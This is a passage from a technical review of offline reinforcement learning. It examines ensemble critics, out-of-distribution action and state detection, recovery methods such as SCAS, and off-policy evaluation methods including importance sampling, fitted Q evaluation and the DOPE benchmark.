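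On Hopper's replay log, the two papers seem to conflict. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues measured a gap of 2,470 with 20 critics, yet An and colleagues found that five or fewer were enough for a good score. An and colleagues used the later v2 logs, and the two implementations may differ in other ways. A policy can also score well while its critics overestimate badly, but that is less likely when the error is several times an expert's discounted return. An and colleagues didn't measure prediction gaps, so we can't tell from their results whether the two papers conflict.

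### Distant actions and accurate values

An and colleagues measured how far the policies moved from the log. They drew 500,000 state-action pairs from each robot's medium log, sampled an action from the trained policy in each state, and computed its Euclidean distance from the logged action. They plotted histograms of these distances for SAC-N, EDAC, CQL, ordinary two-critic soft actor-critic and a random policy, but did not report averages. SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL.

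The histograms are evidence that the ensemble agents stray farther from the log than CQL does, but they don't show how often those agents leave the behaviour policy's support, because they don't include the distances between draws from that policy as a baseline.

The evidence on values comes from a different log, Walker2d's expert data, where EDAC's average Q-value during evaluation was 392. If its return of 5,236 came at a steady rate over 1,000 steps, the discounted return at γ = 0.99 would be about 524. The critics therefore don't appear to overestimate, although the entropy term in their targets could account for part of the difference. This check is rough because it doesn't compare each prediction with the return from the same state. The agent also had little reason to go far from an expert's log.

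For the medium logs, where the researchers did measure distances, the only evidence about the critics is indirect, from the agents' scores:

| Medium log | Cloning | CQL (An and colleagues' runs) | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Hopper | 54.1 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 70.9 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |

An agent with diverged values would be unlikely to reach these scores. But a policy could reach them without leaving the log, by choosing the best supported action at every step. These agents plausibly take actions outside the log without overestimating their value, but An and colleagues never measured support, predicted value and return on the same actions.

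Their results do show that a larger ensemble doesn't help by itself. When they added critics to CQL, its score on Hopper's medium log fell from 61.9 with 2 critics to 43.7 with 100. Taking the minimum over more critics probably made CQL too pessimistic.

### Disagreement about good actions

A penalty for disagreement among an ensemble's critics lets the agent take an unlogged action only if their value estimates already agree, so it may rule out some excellent actions. To check their own method, Yu and colleagues trained critics on a medium-replay log and used state-action pairs from an expert log as out-of-distribution test cases. The critics' estimates were more uncertain for the expert's pairs, which the researchers count as a success. But the expert's actions are good, so a policy that avoids uncertainty would tend to avoid good actions.

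Wang, Zhou and colleagues try to find good unlogged actions by predicting where they lead. Their method, DOSER, classifies each action as follows:

1. Flag the action as out-of-distribution if the diffusion model restores it too poorly from a noisy copy, using the percentile threshold described earlier.
2. For each flagged action, use a learned model of the environment to predict the next state.
3. Check that predicted state in the same way, with a second diffusion model trained on the log's states. If it fails, label the action detrimental.
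4. Otherwise, draw ten actions from the behaviour model, take the one with the highest Q-value and predict its next state too. If the flagged action leads to a state with at least as high a value, label it beneficial. If not, label it detrimental.

The reconstruction error in step 1 follows likelihood closely when the behaviour is simple. Its correlation with the true negative log density was 0.97 on a synthetic mixture of four Gaussians. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay log, its correlation with a variational autoencoder's estimate was 0.78, but that estimate may be wrong.

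The critic then learns different values for the two groups. It moves detrimental actions towards the lowest value possible in the task, which the researchers set at −366 for HalfCheetah. For beneficial actions, the target is

0.9 × [Q(s, best supported action) + difference in next-state value].

This target rarely exceeds the value of the best supported action. If that value is 300, the target exceeds it only when the next state is worth at least 33 more, and a single step rarely makes that much difference. The term also has a weight of only 0.001 in the loss. So if the critic rates a beneficial action above every supported one, that rating will usually come from the network's extrapolation.

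The label also ignores the immediate reward. Suppose a flagged action earns 0 and leads to a state worth 101, while the best supported action earns 5 and leads to a state worth 100. At γ = 0.99, the flagged action is worth about 100 and the supported one about 104, but the rule labels the flagged action beneficial. Ignoring the reward hardly matters when rewards differ little between actions.

### Do the beneficial actions help?

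Wang, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 logged states, let the trained policy choose an action in each, and plotted the critic's values separately for supported, beneficial and detrimental actions. The values for beneficial actions were shifted upwards, while those for detrimental actions clustered near the bottom. They conclude that the beneficial actions lead the policy to high-value regions.

The plot can't support that conclusion, because the critic's training builds in much of the separation. The loss pushes the detrimental group towards the minimum, and the labels depend on learned values. The groups also contain different states, since the policy chose only one action per state, so beneficial actions might have high values simply because they occur in good states. Overestimated actions also have high Q-values, so a high value isn't enough to distinguish a good action from an overestimated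 one.

The ablations provide more independent evidence, because the scores come from running the policies. Averaged over nine locomotion logs, the scores were:

| Treatment of flagged actions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Penalize all of them | 91.6 |
| Penalize only the detrimental ones | 92.1 |
| Also train on the target for beneficial ones | 93.2 |

The full method beat the uniform penalty on every log, but often by very little. The clearest gain was on HalfCheetah's medium-replay log, from 58.8 to 63.0, well beyond the variation between the four training runs. Gains on the medium-expert logs for HalfCheetah and Hopper are harder to attribute to unsupported actions because the thresholds there flag 20% of the logged actions. Some of the benefit may come from no longer penalizing actions inside the support.

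A second experiment tests whether the labels carry useful information. Wang, Zhou and colleagues replaced the environment model with versions from early in its training, which predicted next states less accurately. Returns fell on both HalfCheetah logs they tried, and on medium-replay the score could fall below that of the uniform penalty. Accurate labels therefore matter, at least on this robot. The experiment doesn't establish that a typical beneficial action earns more than the best supported one. Resetting the simulator and trying both actions would test that directly, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

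DOSER's D4RL results don't show a clear advantage over large ensembles. Its average of 93.2 is the highest in the paper's main locomotion table, just ahead of the 93.0 for A2PR, which imitates the better logged actions. The table omits the ensemble method EDAC, which averages 93.5 on the same nine logs in An and colleagues' paper. On the three random logs, where leaving the support should help most, DOSER averages 22.5 and EDAC 23.4. DOSER does better on the two pen-twirling logs, scoring 87.8 and 79.3 against EDAC's 52.1 and 68.2. However, its score on the human demonstrations varies by about 15 points between runs.

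Wang, Li and colleagues report that their density-ranking method averages 84.5 over 15 locomotion logs. EDAC averages 82.9 on those logs. Differences this small between papers could easily come from tuning or implementation.

### Interpolating and extrapolating

The general argument for leaving the support is that an action can be good even if the behaviour policy never took it. Where a critic can interpolate between logged actions, forbidding the actions between them would add little safety and might rule out the best one, particularly when the logged behaviour is poor.

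Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, develop this argument for the convex hull of the data (the set of all weighted averages of logged points) and a small region around it. Their method trains the critic's values at unlogged actions in this region towards the values of nearby logged actions. They prove that the critic's values approximate the true values in this region, and report nearly accurate estimates in practice.

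Relying on the convex hull is risky when the logged behaviour has several peaks. In the earlier steering example, driving straight at the obstacle lies inside the hull, midway between the two logged actions. A critic that smooths between them would assign it about as high a value as either. Restricting the agent to actions very close to logged ones avoids this error but also reduces how far it can improve on the log.

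An unconstrained policy may not stay inside the hull anyway. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the logged actions in various D4RL logs with the actions a learned critic rated highest. The logged actions had an average length of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum, while the highest-rated ones almost always lay at the limit of the allowed range, outside the hull. This doesn't prove that the critic was wrong, because full torque is sometimes the right choice, but there is no logged action further out to keep its estimate from going too high. The interpolation argument therefore doesn't cover many of the actions a policy would choose if it followed its critic.

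Sceptics can also reply that generalization works on D4RL because its simulated robots have unusually smooth dynamics, so a slightly different torque usually leads to a slightly different state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' theory similarly assumes that the distribution of next states changes by at most L times the change in the action. Part of their bound on the lost return is proportional to L. Near an obstacle, or when a robot is about to fall, L can be so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

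Some experiments fit this reply. On HalfCheetah, disagreement among five separately trained environment models exceeded a threshold set on the logged data for fewer than 5% of the policy's actions, so the next states there seem easy to predict. Hopper, which can fall, needed up to 50 times as many critics as HalfCheetah. But Walker2d can fall too, and 20 critics were usually enough for it. In the Atari experiments, where no action lies between two others, agents without safeguards failed on rarely logged actions, though they also had no ensemble to penalize disagreement.

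The Adroit hand tasks involve frequent contact between the hand and objects, so they should be a harder test. On the human pen demonstrations, SAC-N with 100 critics scored 9.5, cloning scored 25.8 and EDAC scored 52.1. An and colleagues suggest that the small log of 5,000 records may partly explain SAC-N's low score. Neither ensemble method scored above 1 on hammering or moving the ball, but CQL and cloning also did badly on those tasks, so generalization beyond the support may not be what caused the failures. DOSER's score of 87.8 on the human pen demonstrations is the best evidence here that such methods can work outside smooth locomotion, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of its actions there were outside the support.

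## Actions at states the log does not contain

The likelihood test scores a policy's actions at logged states, and BCQ, BEAR and SPOT constrain its actions there. A policy can pass every test at logged states and still fail when it runs, because it may reach states that the log doesn't contain. Critic training never queries Q at those states, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues note, so nothing corrects the critic's or the actor's outputs there.

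"Supported action" has no clear meaning at an unlogged state, because the count-based estimate of β(a|s) is zero divided by zero. A behaviour model still returns a density there, but only by extrapolating from other states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines out-of-distribution actions only at logged states and treats unlogged states as a separate problem.

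### How small departures add up

If a policy has a 0.1% chance of leaving the logged states at each step, regardless of what happened before, the chance that it leaves at least once in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.01% per step the chance would be about 10%, and at 1% the policy would be almost certain to leave. At the 0.1% rate, a policy that never returns to the logged states spends an average of about 37% of a 1,000-step episode outside them, compared with only about 1% if it returns after ten steps on average.

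Because of discounting, the gap between predicted and true return understates the loss from leaving the logged states. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 3 per step in logged states, but falls and earns nothing once it leaves them. If the log contains no falls, the critic predicts a return of 300 at γ = 0.99. With a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step, the true discounted return is 3/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 273, only 27 below the prediction. The undiscounted return over 1,000 steps, which determines the D4RL score, drops from 3,000 to about 1,900.

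Mao and colleagues list three ways to reach unlogged states: unsupported actions, randomness in the environment (including unusual starting states), and outside disturbances such as wind. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) gives nearly the same list but excludes disturbances from its scope.

An agent that takes only supported actions can also reach states outside the log, because small moves in the same direction add up. Suppose the behaviour policy moves a vehicle sideways at each step by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. After 100 steps, 99% of the logged vehicles are within 2.58 of the centre. A policy that always moves the vehicle by +0.1 easily passes the likelihood test, since its action is only one standard deviation from the mean. But its vehicle is past 2.58 after 26 steps and reaches 10 after 100.

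### Pairing logged states with rollout states

A researcher can look for such drift by scoring the policy's actions in both kinds of state:

1. Fit a behaviour model to part of the log, as in the likelihood test, and a separate novelty model to the states alone.
2. Set each threshold on held-out trajectories so that it flags 1% of the logged actions or states.
3. Score the policy's actions at the held-out logged states.
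4. Run the policy for, say, 100 episodes and score every state for novelty.
5. Score the policy's actions at the rollout states that pass the novelty test. At novel states, count the steps but don't interpret the action scores.

The novelty score can be the distance to the nearest logged state or a reconstruction error. Wang, Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring reconstruction error at several noise scales, because each scale retains different information.

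As with actions, a 1% threshold produces some false alarms, so one flag doesn't mean that the agent has reached a state outside the log. Requiring, for example, ten flags in a row is safer, provided that held-out logged trajectories rarely meet that condition. The share of episodes with a departure is also worth reporting, because one long departure can account for most of the novel states.

The combination of results suggests where to look for the fault:

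| Flagged actions, logged states | Novel states in rollouts | Flagged actions, familiar rollout states | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Few | The policy stays within the log. If it does badly, its values for supported actions may be wrong. |
| Few | Many | Few | Supported actions, randomness, disturbances or unusual starts carry the agent out of the log. |
| Many | Many | Many | Unsupported actions probably carry the agent out of the log. |
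| Few | Few | Many | The policy leaves the support in states that are rare in the log but common in its rollouts. |
| Many | Few | Few | The policy's unsupported actions are mostly in states it doesn't visit. |

Where both actions and states are flagged, a flagged action that usually comes just before the first novel state is a likely cause of the policy reaching that state. The unsupported actions in the last row don't directly reduce the return, but they can still inflate the critic's targets, because training covers every logged state.

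Published measurements of unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states tend to cover only one of the two. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how often policies chose actions outside a region meant to hold 95% of a behaviour clone's actions, so the baseline is about 5%. The rate was 6.8% for the clone itself, 16.8% for a policy trained with a TD3 objective, and 31.3% for one that imitates the logged actions its critic rates highly. The critics also tended to rate the outside actions higher. These rates alone can't show whether the actions lead to unfamiliar states.

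Mao and colleagues collected 50,000 states from each of three policies trained on HalfCheetah's medium-expert log and plotted them beside logged states. CQL and TD3+BC reached states outside the log, and a critic trained online assigned those states extremely low values. But TD3+BC scored 90.7 on this log, against 91.7 for Mao and colleagues' own method, which stayed almost entirely within the logged states. Either the low-value states made up a small share of the rollouts or the plotted runs were unusual. We can't tell which from the plot alone, because it compresses many dimensions into two and doesn't give the share of states outside the log.

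### Value, extraction or new states?

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park, Frans and colleagues tested whether poor performance comes from the critic, from how the policy is derived from the critic (policy extraction), or from the policy's behaviour in new states. They used methods that finish training the critic before training the policy, so they could vary the amount of data for each separately. If extra data for the policy helps more than extra data for the critic, the policy is the bottleneck.

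They compared three extraction rules:

- **Weighted cloning** (AWR) imitates logged actions, with more weight on those the critic rates highly.
- **Constrained gradient** (DDPG+BC) moves the policy's actions up the critic's slope, with a penalty for departing from logged actions.
- **Sampling** (SfBC) draws candidates from a behaviour clone and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

The experiment covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs. These scores are averages over all data sizes and comparable only within an environment. SARSA is a one-step critic that learns the behaviour policy's values, and the contrastive critic learns how likely an action is to lead to a given goal.

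| Task | Critic | Weighted cloning | Constrained gradient | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | Implicit Q-learning | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| AntMaze, any goal | Implicit Q-learning | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| AntMaze, any goal | Contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| AntMaze, one goal | Implicit Q-learning | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| AntMaze, one goal | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

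On Walker, changing the extraction rule nearly doubled the score, while changing the critic made little difference. The constrained gradient did about as well as weighted cloning or better in 15 of 16 settings. In the one-goal maze, though, success depended on the critic. The rules also differed much less on D4RL's Hopper, where implicit Q-learning scored 53 with weighted cloning and 52 with the constrained gradient.

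The constrained gradient does better partly because it can push the policy's actions outside the convex hull of the logged actions, while weighted cloning keeps them inside. Weighted cloning can also waste data, because a few records may dominate training. For example, a record with weight e¹⁰ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with weight e².

All the critics in this comparison train only on logged actions. The finding that policy extraction often matters more than value learning therefore doesn't extend to critics such as BEAR's, whose targets use the policy's own actions.

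Park and colleagues measured a policy's error, the squared distance between its action and an expert's, at three sets of states: those in the training data, those in held-out trajectories, and those the policy visits when it runs. They trained implicit Q-learning agents offline on six D4RL tasks, then continued training them online. In many environments, the error at visited states fell during online training while the other two errors stayed flat. The error at visited states was also the best predictor of returns. They conclude that current methods may already do about as well as they can at states in the training data.

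That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Interaction adds data from the states the policy visits, so one would expect most of the improvement to be in those states. The set of visited states also changes as the policy improves. Suppose the error is 0.1 in familiar states and 1.0 in novel ones. If the share of novel states falls from 40% to 5%, the average error drops from 0.46 to 0.145, even though the policy is no more accurate in either kind of state. Another weakness, which Park and colleagues acknowledge, is that distance from an expert's action is misleading if several different actions are equally good.

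A smaller experiment isolates generalization better. Park and colleagues trained two behaviour clones, without a critic, to reach goals in AntMaze. One received the robot's position as two coordinates, and the other received the same information as 64 smooth functions of those coordinates. The two clones had nearly identical errors on both training and held-out states, but the second made smaller errors at the states it visited and performed much better. Measuring error on held-out logged states evidently can't detect this kind of failure.

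Park and colleagues also propose nudging each action up the critic's slope while the agent runs:

a ← a + β∇Q(s,a),

where β is here a step size. This improved returns on many of eight tasks, though the researchers used a different step size for different tasks, from 0.0003 to 1. They credit better behaviour in new states. But the base policies came from weighted cloning, their weakest extraction rule overall, and the nudge applies in familiar states too. Some of the gain may simply be better extraction.

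### Later evidence on the bottleneck

Lin and colleagues confirm that policy extraction matters. On 30 goal-reaching tasks, they replaced implicit Q-learning's actor with a behaviour clone that proposes actions for the critic to rank, and average success rose from 47.89% to 68.49%. In Park and colleagues' tests, essentially the same sampling rule usually did worse than the constrained gradient, so the best rule may depend on the task or on how well the clone represents the data. Lin and colleagues also varied the strength of CQL's penalty on a task with two cubes. A strength of 2 produced the fewest unsupported actions, meaning those outside the clone's region, but success was highest at a strength of 10.

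Other work attributes more of the problem to value learning. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) used targets that span several logged steps, which reduces the number of backups between an action and a distant reward. On many long tasks, this substantially improved both final performance and the benefit from extra data. Splitting the policy into levels helped on a different set of tasks, and some tasks were hard to solve at all without it. Either policy learning or value learning can therefore be the bottleneck, depending on the task.

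*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls value generalization a fundamental bottleneck. In its plots, standard critic networks from several algorithms spread values too broadly across states, while a network with more suitable built-in structure was much more accurate. Park and colleagues emphasize the policy instead, but both results suggest that how a network represents states can matter as much as the training rule.

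Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, examined a different kind of new state, which arises because the task changes before the episode starts. A robot arm trains with its shoulder at four points on a circle, then has to work from any point on it. They prove that, under strict assumptions, arbitrarily strong pessimism does no harm if it respects the task's rotational symmetry, but even mild pessimism can do harm if it breaks that symmetry. Uneven coverage in a log can cause pessimism that breaks the symmetry. The result doesn't directly cover an agent that drifts during an episode.

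Some researchers use states from another log as an easier substitute for unfamiliar ones. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) trains policies on HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay logs, then compares their actions with the expert's at states from the expert log. Its method had errors of 0.458 (medium) and 0.560 (medium-replay), against 0.462 and 0.582 for Diffusion-QL. These differences are small, and a weaker policy may drift into different states from the expert's.

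### Training a policy to return to the log

*Back to the Manifold* (2022) had already pointed out that offline agents lack a way to recover from unseen starts or disturbances. SCAS, the method of Mao and colleagues, builds recovery into training. It first fits a model that predicts the next state from a state and an action. For each logged transition from s to s', it then:

1. adds Gaussian noise to s to get a nearby state ŝ;
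2. lets the policy choose an action at ŝ and predicts where that action leads;
3. penalizes the squared distance between the predicted state and s', weighted by exp(α[V(s') − V(s)]).

V(s) is the critic's value for the policy's action in s. At α = 5, the setting in the main experiments, a transition that raises the value by 0.5 gets a weight of 12, and one that lowers it by 0.5 gets 0.08. The policy therefore learns to steer more strongly towards logged states with higher values.

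The noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, on states that are mostly rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so ŝ stays very close to the logged states. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 caused a large drop in performance. Recovering from a large departure from the logged states must therefore depend on how well the policy and the model generalize.

The penalty also affects actions at logged states, because ŝ is nearly the same as s. It is looser than a support constraint, since it allows an unlogged action that leads to the right next state. SCAS's Q-values still stayed close to the average returns from 1,000 rollouts, whereas the same algorithm's Q-values diverged without the penalty. Two earlier state-correction methods also diverged when Mao and colleagues removed the CQL penalty that those methods rely on.

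With one set of hyperparameters, SCAS totalled 810.1 on twelve D4RL locomotion logs, against 718.8 for implicit Q-learning. Hopper accounts for 85 points of the 91-point difference. Better recovery from near-falls could explain the Hopper gain, but SCAS was barely ahead on Walker2d, which can also fall. Since SCAS's penalty also suppresses unsupported actions and favours valuable states, the scores can't isolate the effect of recovery. Recovery also isn't necessary for high locomotion scores. On nine of the logs, the ensemble method EDAC totalled 841.1, against 806.6 for a lightly tuned SCAS, although EDAC scored zero on all six AntMaze tasks.

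The perturbation tests give more direct evidence about recovery. Mao and colleagues added Gaussian noise of magnitude 0.5 to the executed actions and varied the number of noisy steps per episode. SCAS consistently did better than TD3+BC, CQL and an earlier state-correction method, and its performance fell less as the number of noisy steps grew.

In another test, they deleted every record from a rectangle covering a quarter of an open maze, then started the agent, a ball, inside it. SCAS left the rectangle after 22.8 steps on average and scored 571.9, while implicit Q-learning took 37.7 steps and scored 335.0. The starting states are certainly missing from the log, but the ball probably rolls much the same way there as elsewhere, so the learned model could extrapolate easily. A robot that has begun to fall, by contrast, may move in ways unlike anything in its log.

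## Diagnosis when the agent cannot be run

All the recovery tests in the previous section ran the policy in a simulator. A hospital can't let an untested policy treat patients, but it can still apply the likelihood test and plot Q-values during training. To estimate the policy's return, it needs off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by a different policy. The two classic methods are importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation, and both become unreliable when the policy takes actions outside the data's support.

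### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reweights the logged trajectories so that each counts as often as the learned policy would have produced it. Jiang and Xie give the basic version:

1. Compute the discounted return G of each logged trajectory.
2. For each action in the trajectory, divide the learned policy's probability by the behaviour policy's.
3. Multiply these ratios to get the trajectory's weight, ρ = [π(a₀|s₀)/β(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × …
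4. Average ρG over the n trajectories: estimated return = (1/n) Σ ρᵢGᵢ.

A trajectory that π would produce three times as often as β counts three times. The method needs no critic, and its estimate is correct on average as long as β gives some probability to every action π might take.

If π never takes any of the logged actions, every weight is zero, so the estimate is zero regardless of the policy's true value. In a task where logged returns are negative, that zero would look like an improvement. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. When the weights are tiny but not zero, this avoids a misleading estimate near zero, but the result is close to the return of the logged trajectory that π was most likely to produce.

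### One record in a hundred

Weights become very large when π often takes an action that β rarely took. Suppose each trajectory is a single decision between two actions. β takes the common action 99% of the time and the rare one 1% of the time, while π takes the rare one 90% of the time. The common action always earns 1. The rare one earns 10 20% of the time and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 2 on average. The true value of π is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

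The log has 100 decisions, and one of them is the rare action. That record has a weight of 0.9/0.01 = 90, while each of the other 99 has a weight of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. The estimate is (90 × 10 + 10)/100 = 9.1 if the rare action happened to earn 10, and 0.1 if it earned nothing.

No log of this size can give an estimate near 1.9. The possible estimates are about 0.1, 9.1, 18.1 and so on, depending on how many rare records earned 10. The estimate is correct on average over many logs, but a researcher has only one log, and about 82% of such logs would give 0.1. Most of the rest would give 9.1.

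The effective sample size, (Σρ)²/Σρ², reveals this problem without requiring the true value. Here it is 10,000/8,101, or about 1.2, so the 100 decisions carry about as much information as one.

Longer trajectories make the problem worse because the per-step ratios multiply. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a coin-tossing behaviour policy like the one in the first section. For a policy that always takes the first action, a 20-step trajectory has a weight of 2²⁰, about a million, if every toss matched the policy, and zero otherwise. Only about one trajectory in a million matches, even though both actions are well inside the support. Even a ratio of 1.1 per step grows to about 14,000 over 100 steps. Voloshin (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, identifies horizon length as the main cause of poor estimates.

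### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids the product of ratios by training a new critic for the finished policy:

1. Fix the policy π and start with any critic f₀.
2. For each logged record (s, a, r, s'), compute the target y = r + γfₖ₋₁(s', π(s')).
3. Fit the next critic, fₖ, by minimizing the average of (f(s,a) − y)² over the log.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Average the final critic's values for the policy's actions in the log's initial states.

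This works well for the coin-tossing log. Jiang and Xie bound the error of a closely related method by a quantity that grows with √C, where C is the largest ratio of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the log. In the coin example, C is 2 for trajectories of any length.

If π takes an action that never appears in the log, C is infinite and this bound guarantees nothing. The target in step 2 then contains the new critic's own estimate for that action. In the first section's worked example, a new critic that also valued the unlogged action at 14 would reproduce the inflated target of 13.6, no matter how many times the fit was repeated.

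FQE has one advantage over the agent's original critic. The policy is fixed, so it can't keep adjusting to the new critic's mistakes. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues retrained critics for finished policies, the upward bias disappeared. But they used fresh data, and an analyst with a single log may have to reuse the training data, which risks repeating the original critic's errors.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. It starts from the FQE value and uses importance weights to correct it wherever logged rewards differ from the critic's predictions. For a single decision, the formula is

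average over the log of [ Σₐ π(a)Q(a) + ρ(r − Q(logged action)) ].

In the two-action example, suppose the critic's value for the common action is correct at 1, but its value for the rare action is 14. FQE alone then gives 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 1 = 12.7. If the log contains one record of the rare action, with a reward of 0, the correction is 90 × (0 − 14)/100 = −12.6, which lowers the estimate to 0.1. If the log contains no record of the rare action, there is no correction and the estimate stays at 12.7, more than six times the true value.

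### Why the training error is a poor guide

In a random environment, comparing FQE critics by their squared temporal-difference error on held-out records can favour the wrong one. Suppose state s gives no reward and leads with equal probability to A or B, which end the episode with rewards of 0 and 20. Without discounting, the correct values of s, A and B are 10, 0 and 20. The correct critic has a squared error of 100 at the first step, because its value for s differs by 10 from its value for either next state, and 0 at the second. A critic that also values s at 10 but values A at 5 and B at 15 has a squared error of 25 at each step, for a total of 50, half that of the correct critic.

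Jiang and Xie trace this to noise in the targets, because the amount of noise depends on the critic being tested. In ordinary regression the noise is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

### How well the estimates rank policies

Someone choosing between trained policies doesn't need exact values if the estimates rank the policies correctly. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested value estimates for 10 to 96 policies per task. They ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true value, then scored the estimates by absolute error, rank correlation, and regret, which is how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one available.

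Their benchmark, DOPE, has two parts. One is based on RL Unplugged, a collection of offline tasks. Its logs come from agents that explored while learning, and the candidate policies were trained on those same logs, so policies and data overlap. In the D4RL part, the policies come from separate online training and may take quite different actions from those in the log. Fu and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.69 for the RL Unplugged part and 0.25 for the D4RL part. The two parts also contain different tasks, so poor overlap may not explain the whole drop.

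The median results over nine RL Unplugged tasks were:

| Method | Rank correlation | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 44.3 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 24.6 |
| FQE, squared loss | 0.70 | 27.9 |
| FQE, distributional critic | 0.69 | 12.7 |
| Learned model of the environment | 0.90 | 9.7 |

The last method uses a model that predicts the next state one number at a time, and runs the policy inside that model. The two versions of FQE rank policies equally well, but one has less than half the error of the other, so a good ranking doesn't prove that the values are accurate.

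Medians hide large failures on individual tasks. On a ball-insertion task, the learned model had a rank correlation of −0.33, which is worse than guessing. On a humanoid running task, importance sampling was among the best methods, with a correlation of 0.91, while FQE with squared loss scored −0.02. When the distributional version of FQE did badly, it severely overestimated poor policies, which is the error most likely to lead someone to choose a bad agent.

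On the D4RL tasks, FQE with squared loss had the lowest error and regret, but importance sampling and the doubly robust method ranked policies better. No method had a low absolute error on AntMaze.

Importance sampling was at a disadvantage in these tests because some candidate policies were deterministic. Fu and colleagues had to add artificial noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to those policies before they could compute any weights. With so little noise, a logged action 0.1 away from the policy's choice in one dimension gets about 2 × 10⁻²² of the weight of an exact match. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used candidate policies with four levels of added noise and obtained more accurate importance-sampling and doubly robust estimates than DOPE had, as one would expect if overlap between policy and log is the limiting factor.

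### Policies that stay close are easier to judge

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the clearest evidence that overlap matters. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of ten tasks with three algorithms. All three train their critics by the same rule and differ only in how they train the policy. Behavioural cloning copies the logged actions, critic-regularized regression (CRR) copies mainly those the critic rates highly, and D4PG, a relative of DDPG, trains its policy only to maximize the critic's value estimate.

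The agents' own critics overestimated their value on every task. The error was largest for D4PG, smaller for CRR and smallest for behavior cloning, so it grew with the policy's freedom to choose actions outside the logged data. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to be the best algorithm according to its critics' estimates but was actually the worst.

Re-evaluating the policies with FQE greatly reduced the overestimation for all three algorithms, even though FQE used the same logged data. D4PG's estimates were the least accurate both before and after re-evaluation, so FQE is least reliable for the policies that most need checking.

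Paine and colleagues also compared ways of summarizing a critic in one number. The average value of the policy's actions in initial states worked best. The average over all logged states was slightly worse, and the training error was clearly worse, consistent with the example above. They conclude that offline selection can work reliably if the analyst chooses the algorithm, the estimator and the summary carefully.

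### Settings for the estimator

FQE needs a network size, a learning rate and a stopping point, just like the agent it evaluates. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation. They propose a selection method without such settings and demonstrate it on discrete-action tasks such as Atari. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the problem as unsolved, since both the agent and the estimator typically need calibration with information from outside the log.

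Even the benchmark studies used the true values of policies to tune their estimators. Fu and colleagues did this for one estimator on a cart-and-pole task, then kept the same settings elsewhere. That is a reasonable compromise in research, but a hospital has no similar task in which the true values are known.

In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) examine the training curves of a conservative critic, such as CQL's. If the average Q-value of the logged actions rises and then falls, they diagnose overfitting, regularize the network and select a checkpoint near the peak. If the training loss stays high, they diagnose underfitting and use a larger network. They applied these rules to simulated and real robot arms.

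The rule of picking the checkpoint with the highest Q-values depends on the critic's pessimism. If the critic's values diverge upwards, the rule always picks the latest checkpoint, which is probably the worst. The rule also can't compare agents trained with different penalties, because a stronger penalty lowers the Q-values whether or not the policy is worse.

Newer estimators mostly generate trajectories to simulate what the policy would do. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes energy-based transition models, from 2024, as the state of the art on DOPE, well ahead of earlier methods. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) uses a diffusion model to join pieces of logged trajectories into longer ones that follow the policy. Both papers still use FQE and importance sampling as baselines. Generating trajectories avoids long products of importance ratios, but the model must predict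 where unlogged actions lead, so it extrapolates instead of the critic.

### A robot that plays checkers

Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, trained agents to adjust a robot's facial expression and the difficulty of its play to a human opponent's mood. The agents have nine actions and 18 states, each of which combines the score, the person's expression and their physiological arousal. The log contains 232 steps from five people, and the robot chose its actions uniformly at random.

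The behaviour policy takes each action with probability 1/9 in every state, so every action is inside the support. But the log contains only 63% of the 162 state-action pairs, so the critic estimates the values of the other 60 or so without data. A support constraint can't help here, because the behaviour policy could have taken the missing actions.

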